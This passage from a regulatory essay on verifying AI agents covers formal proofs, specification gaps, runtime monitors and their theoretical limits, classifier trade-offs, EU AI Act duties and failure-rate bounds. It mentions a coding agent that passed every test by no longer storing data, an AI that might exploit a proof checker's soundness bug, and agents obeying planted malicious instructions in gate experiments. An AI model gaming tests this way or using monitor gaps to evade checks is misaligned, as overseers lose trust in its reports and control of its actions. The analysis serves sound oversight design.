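This weakens an important objection to requiring proof. When only a few specialists could verify software, the requirement would have shut out most small firms. Complying will now cost much less, at least for conventional software. Large neural networks remain much harder to verify, as the verification competition described earlier showed.

Proofs that are easy to produce still need careful checking. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody has yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false statement. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted might exploit such a bug without anyone intending it to. A regulator can reduce this risk by running several checkers written by different teams.

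### What a specification leaves out

A proof establishes the statement that someone wrote down, which may not be what the law requires. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but examples that support their argument are easy to find.

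Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a good specification, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by having it no longer store the data. The database still passed every test because none of them checked that it stored data. A proof would not have prevented this if the specification had left out the same requirement.

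Translating prose into formal language can also go wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. For a regulator, a mismatch between two versions of a proof matters little if the formal statement is right and the formal proof is valid, but a mismatch between the law and the formal statement is a serious problem. The theorem rules out a general method for all texts, as Rice's does for programs, but it does not prevent lawyers and engineers from agreeing on a formula for one payment limit.

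Many legal terms have no agreed translation into a formula. A court decides whether somebody took "reasonable" care after hearing facts that the legislature could not have listed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases of "harm". They also warn against replacing harm with something easier to measure, because a capable system may score well on the substitute and still do harm.

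"Discriminate" has the opposite problem, since it can have several precise meanings that conflict. Suppose the payments agent handles 1,000 invoices from large suppliers, 20 of which contain errors, and 1,000 from small suppliers, 100 of which contain errors. One definition of fairness requires the agent to hold back every invoice with an error and no others, so small suppliers wait for their money five times as often. Another requires it to hold back the same share of invoices from each group, so it must delay correct invoices from large suppliers or pay incorrect ones from small suppliers. A provider could prove that its agent meets either definition, but no agent can meet both, and a proof can't establish which one the law should use.

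The payments agent's possible duties therefore differ greatly in how much a provider could prove:

| Duty | What the provider could prove | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain human approval above 10,000 euros | No larger payment leaves the routine without a valid approval code | Whether the person who approved it read the invoice |
| Stay within a monthly budget | Payments and maximum fees never exceed the budget | Whether the bank keeps to the maximum fees |
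| Pay each invoice only once | The agent never pays the same invoice number twice | Whether a supplier billed the same work under two numbers |
| Pay only genuine invoices | Every payment matches a recorded order | Whether the order was genuine |
| Treat suppliers fairly | Nothing, until someone chooses a definition | Whether it is the right definition |
| Take reasonable care | Nothing | Everything a court would have to decide |

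Even the approval limit requires somebody to decide which exchange rate applies to an invoice in dollars, and whether five payments of 10,000 euros for one bill count as one payment. A legislature or regulator can settle these questions quickly, but defining fairness could take years, and the definition might still be wrong for a case nobody had thought of.

The contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues offer a partial solution. The parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with fixed instructions, and agree to accept its verdict. The payments agent could then prove that it never delayed a supplier without the expert's consent. But this would prove only that the agent followed a procedure, not that the delays were fair, and suppliers might learn to word their invoices to get favourable verdicts.

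A legislature could also replace "treat suppliers fairly" with "pay undisputed invoices in order of their due dates". That rule is easy to specify but narrower. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and his co-authors see some benefit in having to choose, because it makes people think harder about what a rule will do. But courts lose much of their freedom to deal with unfairness the legislature didn't foresee.

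### What a proof assumes about the world

In the best-known criticism of these proposals, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs concern symbols, while the dangers people worry about arise in the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that it was free of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

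A payments agent depends on fewer assumptions, but they matter just as much. The approval codes must be hard to forge, the hardware must work, and the bank must not accept instructions from elsewhere. Some assumptions are easy to miss. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a bank may act on an instruction before sending confirmation, so their payments module records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record even if no reply arrives. Otherwise the agent might count the money as unspent and correctly prove from its records that it could spend the money again.

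A proof of compliance also depends on assumptions about people. If a fraudster imitates the finance director's voice and persuades a clerk to approve a payment of 50,000 euros, the firm loses the money even though the agent obeyed its specification.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one in the proof. A provider could prove one chatbot safe and run another on its servers. Some processors can partly address this by producing a signed report of the software they are running, which the parties to a proof-carrying contract would check before signing. That makes it harder to swap the program, but it can't rule out a fault in the processor. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

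The sharpest disagreement is over how much of the world anyone can model. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk at FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about how little biologists know, and adds that verified software is welcome but no substitute for other work on AI safety.

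One reader replied under Dickson's post that the actual proposal was only for machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That guarantee would be useful and needs only a list of sequences and a precise test for matching them. But the reply is only partly fair to Dickson, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Verifying that would require the biological knowledge Dickson says is missing.

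Omohundro answered in the comments on the post that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design systems so that their safety is provable, which the halting problem does not prevent. Omohundro added that the main aim was to protect infrastructure from attack, for example by proving that a system does not leak its secret keys. Another commenter accepted that programmers can prove how their own program will behave, but asked how they could prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To specify that, they would need to know every such bug in advance. Omohundro's answer works for a system that defends itself, but the objection is strongest against a duty to prove that a system will never harm anything else.

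Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They point out that a world model can include uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be very dangerous, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can inspect. The point about explicit assumptions is more useful to a regulator, who can challenge an assumption only after somebody has written it down.

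### What a statute could require providers to prove

Requiring proof makes most sense when a rule is precise, the actions it covers pass through a channel the provider controls, and a single violation could do serious damage. The approval limit, a ban on making listed pathogens, and a requirement that a power station's control system accept commands only from authorised operators all meet these conditions. A ban on harmful advice from a chatbot is not precise enough, and no advance in automated proof will change that.

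For the payments agent, the statute could require a machine-checkable proof that no payment instruction above 10,000 euros leaves the system without a valid approval. The proof should cover everything that can send money, but it does not have to cover the language model's reasoning. The regulator should write or approve the specification, because a provider that writes its own can choose one that is easy to satisfy. The regulator should also publish it, so that suppliers, banks and security researchers can try to find gaps before criminals exploit them.

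The provider should have to submit a list of assumptions with the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. The bank might be responsible for rejecting instructions from other sources, and the firm for training its clerks. The provider would also have to show that the software in use is the software the proof covers, and supply a new proof whenever it changes a part that the old proof relied on.

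The statute should keep the duty to treat suppliers fairly as an ordinary legal standard, which courts can apply to the agent's payment records. A valid proof about the approval limit should not be a defence to a claim under that standard, or to a claim from a firm whose clerk approved a forged invoice because the agent said it was genuine.

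## Requiring monitoring while the system runs

A proof of compliance has to cover everything an agent might ever do, whereas a runtime monitor only has to check the agent's next action and block it if necessary. A legislature could therefore allow a payments agent whose behaviour nobody can predict, on condition that every payment request goes through a monitor first.

### Judging one action at a time

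*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. When the agent requests an action, the monitor pauses it, works out the situation that would result and checks that situation against the rule. If the rule allows it, the action goes ahead and the monitor updates its records. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action, leaves its records unchanged and sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

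Suppose the payments agent may send each supplier at most 25,000 euros a day. It has already paid one supplier 9,000 euros twice today, and now requests another 8,000. That would bring the total to 26,000, so the monitor blocks the request and the total stays at 18,000. A request for 7,000 euros later the same day goes through.

The same method works on the Goldbach agent. If it ever requests its 50,000 euros, the monitor blocks the payment, and nobody has to settle Goldbach's conjecture first.

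The agent and monitor together obey the rule. The agent by itself may still violate it, and years of successful monitoring would not prove otherwise. The monitor also does not make the agent useful, since an agent that never pays anybody passes every check.

Researchers have built several monitors of this kind for AI agents. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, which checks the name and contents of every tool request against fixed rules, and another monitor whose rules can depend on what happened earlier, even across several agents.

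### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the basic limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that a rule must therefore meet three requirements:

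- It must judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. A monitor that let a violation pass in the hope of a later remedy could not be sure that the remedy would come.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are *safety properties*. Let s[..i] be the first i steps of a run s. A rule is a safety property if, for every run s that breaks it, there is some i such that every continuation of s[..i] also breaks it. The payment rule is a safety property because any run that breaks it contains an unapproved payment of more than 10,000 euros, and no later event changes that.

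A monitor usually can't enforce a rule that something good must happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has delivered, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop working.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static checking, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Static checking can exactly enforce only decidable rules, and a monitor can enforce those too by running the same check when the program loads. A monitor can also enforce rules that are undecidable in advance, such as a ban on a particular action, by "waiting until a prohibited event is about to occur".

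Static checking still has practical advantages. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before the program runs, whereas a monitor may stop a task partway through and leave someone to undo the completed steps.

Rewriting, the other alternative, changes a program before it runs. The new version must obey the rule, and a program that already obeyed it must behave as before. For the payment rule, a rewriter could insert a check before every payment instruction, which amounts to building the monitor into the agent. Rewriting can also enforce some rules that monitoring can't. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and programs must behave exactly as they would if the file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this rule exactly, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and there is no limit on how long it might have to wait for the two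 to match. A rewriter can change the program so that every list of the folder's contents omits the file, without having to find out whether the original program would have reacted to it.

Even rewriting a program cannot guarantee every desirable property. Hamlen and colleagues proved, for example, that no rewriter can make every program stop on at least one input while preserving the behaviour of programs that already do.

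AI agents add the difficulty that many of their actions are irreversible. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must allow, block or replace each tool request before it takes effect. A perfect gate would let no violation through, whatever the agent requests, and would never alter a run in which every request is compliant. Ray proves that a gate can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise, from the information it has, whether the actions so far plus the next one are still acceptable. (The result excludes rules that no run can satisfy.)

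A gate for the payment rule is sound, complete and certain to finish. This is consistent with the earlier result that no checker of agents can have all three properties, because the gate checks only single requests and doesn't have to determine whether the agent will obey in future.

Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the gate lets a payment through, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to send the confirmation. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Ray's gates must allow or block a payment immediately, but a legislature can get the same result by requiring confirmation before payment.

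### What evidence can settle about three duties

Suppose the payments agent has two further duties. It must eventually answer every complaint from a supplier. It also publishes a payment calendar, which must not depend on whether the firm's owners are secretly planning to sell the firm. Theorems by Pérez-Acle show what a procedure could confirm about agents with each duty, even if it could read their code and take as long as it liked:

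| Duty | Can it confirm every violator? | Can it confirm every compliant agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than 10,000 euros without approval | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every complaint | No | No |
| Never let the calendar depend on the secret | No | No |

The first row restates the earlier result about the payment rule. For the rule about complaints, no finite record can show either compliance or violation. An agent that has answered a thousand complaints may ignore the next, and a complaint that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow.

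For the calendar, a tester could run two copies of the agent, tell only one of them about the sale, and compare what they publish. If the third entries differ, the tester has confirmed a leak. But suppose one copy has published a third entry and the other hasn't. The second copy may just be slow, in which case the calendars may turn out the same, or it may never publish another entry. By the halting problem, no procedure can always tell which, so some leaks remain unconfirmed for ever. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because calendars that have matched so far may differ in the next entry. (Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing. If a delay could itself reveal the sale, the law would need a different rule.)

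A monitor in a working firm has even less information than this tester. The firm is either for sale or not, so the monitor sees only one calendar. Schneider pointed out that whether information has leaked depends partly on what the program would have published in the other case.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general result that covers all three duties. A class of agents is confirmable exactly when two conditions hold. A finite record of visible events must be enough to show that an agent belongs to the class, whatever it does afterwards, and a machine must be able to list all such records.

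Legislative drafters can therefore test a rule quickly by asking whether an agent that never does anything visible would obey it. If it would, no procedure can confirm every compliant agent, because an agent that has done nothing so far may be about to break the rule. If it wouldn't, no procedure can confirm every violator, because an agent that has been inactive so far may be about to do what the rule requires. The only exceptions are rules that all agents obey or all agents break.

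### Drafting rules that evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle advises anyone who wants certifiable rules to base compliance on something the agent visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. Once the agent has published the attestation before acting, it has complied, and nothing it does later changes that.

A law might require a recorded approval before every payment above 10,000 euros. No record can show that an agent will always comply, because the duty covers all future payments. But a monitor can enforce the duty by checking for the approval when the agent requests each payment, and blocking the payment if there is none. If the law instead required somebody to review each large payment "in due course", the payment would go out before the review, and a monitor could never establish a violation because the review might still happen.

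Many ordinary instructions for AI agents already have this form. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for the written instructions that agents follow, describes typical rules that allow an action only after a particular check. In one example, certain files must pass validation before the agent hands them on.

An open-ended duty like the one about complaints needs a deadline. If the agent must answer within 14 days, the log shows on the fifteenth day whether it has. But a monitor can't enforce the deadline by blocking the agent's actions because, as Schneider observed, nobody can stop time from passing. The monitor can only report the breach, or pass the complaint to an employee on the tenth day.

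Schneider noted that a limit counted in the program's own steps is different, since a monitor can stop the program before it reaches the limit. The law could, for instance, allow the agent at most 50 further payments while a complaint is waiting, and the monitor would block the fifty-first. The limit still doesn't guarantee an answer, but it gives the firm a strong reason to make sure the complaint is answered.

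Deadlines also don't ensure that answers are good. An automatic message saying "We have received your complaint" might count as an answer, so the drafters would have to specify what an answer must contain, limited to what a machine can check.

For the secret sale, the drafters could use a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a certain file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file and block all messages from then on. If the payments agent were blocked from publishing anything after reading about the sale, the calendar could not reveal what the agent had read.

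However, the monitor also blocks harmless entries. Any rule strict enough to imply the original one will protect the secret, even a rule that forbids the agent to do anything, so a strict rule is not necessarily well drafted. Here it would be better to keep information about the sale out of the records that the calendar program receives, as in the secret file example. That would be a restriction on design rather than monitoring.

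A regulator that writes many such rules will want to find any that can never block anything, since these probably contain mistakes. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this for every rule if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because two such counters can imitate any program. The problem becomes decidable for a simpler language, in which counters only go up and each is compared only with fixed numbers. That language can still express a daily limit for each supplier, or a ban on sending anything after a user has withdrawn permission. A regulator therefore has a good reason to keep the language of its rules simple, even if the agents can run any program.

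### What a monitor needs in practice

A machine must be able to recognise the forbidden act. A payment above 10,000 euros without an approval number is easy to recognise, but other acts can be harder, depending on how the agent makes its requests. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from uploading a copy of a certain file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the monitor can apply the rule exactly. If it has one general tool that accepts any typed command, the monitor can only approximate the rule, because applying it exactly would require working out what each command does.

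A ban on "harmful advice" fails this condition however the agent makes its requests. Suppose suppliers can also ask the payments agent for financial advice, and it tells one of them to postpone a tax payment. That may save a healthy business some interest but ruin one close to bankruptcy. The words are the same in both cases, and any harm comes months later. No field in the message shows whether the advice is harmful, so the monitor has to rely on a classifier, a program that estimates how likely harm is.

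A classifier misses some harmful messages and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the score at which it blocks a message makes it miss fewer harmful messages but block more harmless ones. Ray proves that, for a single decision, the information available to the classifier limits how good this trade-off can be, and that no combination of filters using the same information can beat that limit.

Classifiers that miss few malicious instructions can block most ordinary ones. Ray had 23 classifiers judge 97 ordinary instructions to an AI agent and 35 malicious ones. When Ray set them to miss at most 5% of the malicious instructions, all of them blocked everything, partly because 35 examples are too few to justify a less cautious setting. When the limit was 10%, a classifier based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. The instructions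 were short texts without context, so a classifier with more information might do better.

A law could define harmful advice as whatever a named classifier flags, much as proof-carrying contracts rely on appointed experts, but this would make the classifier's mistakes part of the law. The legislature might do better to require an adviser's approval before the system takes a narrower action, such as recommending a particular loan. Otherwise, the monitor will make some errors in enforcing the ban on harmful advice, and a provider can't honestly promise that it will stop every violation.

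Like McCann's gateway, the monitor must also cover every route to the forbidden act. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks the computing power to enforce a rule from one that cannot observe the relevant events. A better monitor may solve the first problem, but solving the second requires access to more events. According to Schneider, the program must also be unable to alter the monitor or its records.

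A monitor can cover more actions if it is placed at a point they all pass through. Every payment from the firm's account passes through the bank, so a limit that the bank enforces covers payments the firm's own software might miss. But the bank may not know which employee approved an invoice. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all their separate rules, so the bank could enforce the daily limit while the firm's software checks approvals.

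The monitor must also be able to stop the act in time. Basin and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can prevent a payment if it receives the request before the bank does, but it can only report the payment if it reads about it in the bank statement that evening.

Sometimes the last chance to intervene comes well before the violation. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back by force. When a program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next program. If the first program then uses it again, a monitor can detect the conflict but cannot prevent it. The monitor would have had to intervene when the first program reported that it had finished, but there is no general way to determine at that point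 whether a program will use the resource again.

Finally, blocking an action must itself be safe. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor that can only shut programs down cannot enforce a rule against shutting down. In a more realistic case, a monitor that blocks payment of the firm's electricity bill because it lacks an approval could leave the firm without power. Ray's theorem about gates assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, and it leaves out the delay and the agent's response.

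Ray's experiments show that such responses matter. In 949 test runs without a gate, an agent carried out a planted malicious instruction 45 times. With a strict gate it did so 4 times, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool requests, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the gate, the gate prevented 34 failures of this kind, but 5 others occurred only when it was present. Recordings of an agent working without a monitor are therefore not enough to show how the two will behave together.

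### Run-time assurance in aviation

Stopping is rarely safe for an aircraft in flight, so aviation engineers have developed *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler and more trusted system. The standards organisation ASTM sets out the method in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones.

The standard is for software and equipment that engineers cannot certify in the usual way, such as an autopilot based on machine learning. It calls this part the complex function and surrounds it with four components that do have to meet normal aviation requirements:

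1. An input manager checks the data from sensors and elsewhere, for example by rejecting a compass reading above 360 degrees.
2. A safety monitor continuously checks the complex function's output, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both.
3. A recovery function can take over and keep the aircraft safe.
4. A switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs, and never from both at once.

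The designer must set two limits. The outer limit is the boundary of safe behaviour, and the arrangement has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The monitor acts at an inner limit, which leaves the aircraft enough time to recover.

US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that works this way to prevent crashes into the ground. The pilot takes the place of the complex function, since even a trained pilot can lose consciousness or become disoriented. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, pulls the aircraft up, and returns control once the way ahead is clear.

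Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. If detecting the danger and switching over take half a second, and the aircraft loses another 250 metres while it pulls up, the monitor has to act at least 300 metres above the ground. A cautious designer would add a margin, but with a margin of 500 metres, the autopilot would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose.

The standard requires designers to account for every delay, from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It only recommends that they achieve an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. Designers must also work out the conditions in which some monitor can detect the danger and some recovery function can deal with it, and the system may operate only in those conditions. If the monitor works in all conditions but the autopilot can pull up safely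 only above a certain speed, the system may not operate below that speed.

Engineers must make the four simpler components as reliable as a safety assessment of the aircraft requires, but they don't have to predict what the complex function will do. ASTM hopes this approach will let authorities accept functions that have been hard to certify, and let engineers update the complex function without certifying everything again. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. When ASTM published the standard, there was no accepted official guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

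A regulator could also ask for a recovery function in the payments agent. When the monitor blocks a payment, the software could queue the invoice for an employee, and a simple program could go on paying rent and electricity from a list the firm had approved in advance. The employee would need to deal with the queued invoices before they fell due, which involves the same kind of timing calculation as for the aircraft. Much of what a general assistant does has no such fallback. If a monitor stops it halfway through a conversation with somebody in distress, saying nothing may also do harm.

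### Logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale

The EU AI Act imposes several duties that cover high-risk systems while they are running, though none applies before December 2027. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A log makes it possible to confirm a forbidden payment afterwards, but does not prevent one. If it records payments but not approvals, it cannot show whether the agent broke the rule. If the firm deletes logs after six months and its auditors check the accounts once a year, the relevant log may be gone by the time they find a suspicious payment.

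The log in McCann's programming language is more closely connected to control, because the gateway must record each decision before the action can happen. The gateway may base its decisions only on information it can also store, so an auditor can repeat each decision later.

Human oversight under Article 14 can prevent harm from a fast agent only if the agent waits for a person's approval before acting. Suppose the payments agent makes 1,000 payments a day, each within seconds of the request. An employee with a stop button will nearly always be too late. If the 20 largest payments require approval, the same employee can examine each of them before it is made.

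The Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification already has this form. Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who checked the result. A machine can verify that the two confirmations exist and were made before anyone acted on the result, but not how carefully the two people looked.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout the systems' lifetime, and to evaluate whether the systems still comply. This post-market monitoring suits duties that no mechanism can enforce action by action. A provider could count how many complaints go unanswered for more than 14 days, or compare how long small and large suppliers wait to be paid. The results come too late to help suppliers who have already waited, but they can help the provider correct the agent.

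None of these articles expressly requires automatic blocking of a particular forbidden action. Article 15 comes close by listing "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to make a system robust, but it leaves the choice to the provider. For a rule as precise as the payment limit, a regulator could reasonably insist on blocking, because a log and a stop button protect much less well and cost almost as much.

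The regulator should also ask for a record of the requests that the monitor blocked. If the monitor blocked 50 unapproved payments last week, nobody has broken the payment rule, but the provider can see from the record that only the monitor is preventing violations. The provider should find out why the agent attempted those payments before the firm gives the agent a tool that the monitor doesn't cover.

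## Requiring a bound on the probability of failure

A monitor can enforce the payment limit exactly, but it can only estimate whether an invoice is genuine or a piece of advice is harmful. For duties that depend on such estimates, a legislature can accept some failures but limit how often they happen. A *failure bound* is a claim, held with a stated confidence, that the probability of failure per use or per hour is below a stated number. A provider whose agent has no monitor could also make such a claim about the payment limit, for example that it is 95% confident the agent makes a forbidden payment on fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices.

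### Why a checker that flips coins doesn't help

A checker that makes some of its choices at random might seem to offer a way round Rice's theorem. Even if it were right about any given agent only two times in three, anyone who wanted more certainty could run it repeatedly and take the majority verdict.

Pérez-Acle proves that no such checker can exist for an undecidable property, because an ordinary program could replace it. The program runs the checker on every possible sequence of coin flips, for one step on each sequence of one flip, then for two steps on each sequence of two flips, and so on. At each stage it calculates the share of sequences that have led to each verdict. The share for the right verdict grows towards at least two thirds, so it eventually passes one half, while the share for the wrong verdict never exceeds one third. The program returns the first verdict whose share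 passes one half, so it always finishes and is always right. It would therefore be a universal test, which cannot exist for an undecidable property.

Randomness doesn't help a sound checker either. Suppose a checker never approved a violator and gave every compliant agent some chance of approval, however small. A program could then confirm any compliant agent by trying sequences of coin flips until one led to approval. No such program can exist, because the agents that obey the payment rule are not a confirmable class.

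A bound on a single agent's probability of failure is a much weaker claim than the reliability required of the coin-flipping checker, which must hold for every agent, including those written to defeat it. The probability in a failure bound comes from which invoices happen to arrive. The bound leaves open whether the agent will always obey the rule. An agent that breaks it on one invoice in a billion easily meets a bound of 1 in 10,000.

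### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a tester gives the agent n invoices, drawn independently from the population it will handle in use, and each has probability p of causing a forbidden payment. The probability that the agent processes all n without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

The tester wants to rule out failure rates of q or more. If the true rate were that high, the probability of n independent trials without a failure would be at most (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − q) is about −q when q is small, n is about 3/q. So n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

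| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Failures still allowed at a million payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

Thirty thousand clean trials are enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. But if the provider's agents make a million payments a day across all its customers, that bound still allows up to 100 forbidden payments a day on average.

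The 95% means that an agent that fails on 1 in 10,000 invoices or more will pass the test at most one time in 20. A provider could exploit this by submitting many versions. If it submits 20 versions that each fail on exactly 1 in 10,000 invoices, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The regulator therefore has to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 20,000 invoices has half the failure rate the bound allows, but it has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 invoices without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would have to fail only about once in 285,000 invoices. A longer test can allow for a failure, since one failure in about 47,000 trials supports the same bound. But the tester must fix the length in advance, and not extend the test after seeing a failure.

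### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known target of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a given system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and an aircraft has many such systems.

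Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

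Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs from which experimenters had removed one bug after another, and assumed that each program would keep improving at the same pace. One program would have reached the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the software must run for a long time again before anyone can trust it.

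A regulator cannot easily make up the difference with other knowledge either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. A developer's good record is also limited evidence. If ten products built with the same method have all met the target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the eleventh will is 11/12. An AI company whose last ten models met the target would therefore still have a one-in-twelve chance of missing it with the next, even if that model is no more novel than the others were.

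Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in real life, which matters for the payments agent because invoices arrive slowly. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can hardly run it faster than real life. But a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days of testing to meet their target. If a simulated invoice takes ten seconds, one computer can process 30,000 in three and a half days, and 10,000 computers can process 3 billion in about five weeks.

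Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks the results is correct. Three billion trials with no recorded failures are weak evidence if the marking software mistakes dollars for euros. For harmful advice, marking is the hard part, and more computing power does not help if we can't tell which answers were failures.

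### How aviation and nuclear regulators respond

Regulators in both industries rely on other evidence as well as testing. The one-in-a-billion requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cited excluded software faults. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982. Its current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains that the FAA meant these numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. For mistakes in design and programming, the guidance describes "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct them.

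The FAA also admits that some probabilities cannot be known. Emergency evacuations vary so much that nobody can work out how likely certain failures of cabin safety equipment are. For this equipment, the FAA instead accepts requirements for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

Littlewood and Strigini criticised the software standard that aviation used in the 1990s. They thought the authorities had demanded a very low failure probability, recognised that nobody could prove it, and accepted an inadequate substitute. Others have used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that regulators can't insist on evidence that nobody can produce. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good development practice is evidence that software may have no faults, but does not establish any particular failure rate. This seems right, and it applies equally to AI companies'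 safety frameworks. A regulator can reasonably require a company to follow its framework, but shouldn't treat compliance as proof of any particular failure rate.

Nuclear targets have become stricter too. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, had to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million each time it had to act. The limit for the protection system of the UK EPR, a later British reactor design, was 1 in a billion.

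Nuclear regulators don't expect tests to establish such figures. A report on nuclear software from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) points out that a safety assessment can't be limited to checking and testing the finished code. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't consider claims of complete certainty credible for complex digital systems. It holds that neither testing nor an audit of the development process gives adequate assurance on its own, and recommends combining different kinds of evidence so that each covers gaps in the others. The British regulator's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) called its approach a "multi-legged procedure", in which one leg is the quality of the developer's work and the other is independent checking to build confidence in the result.

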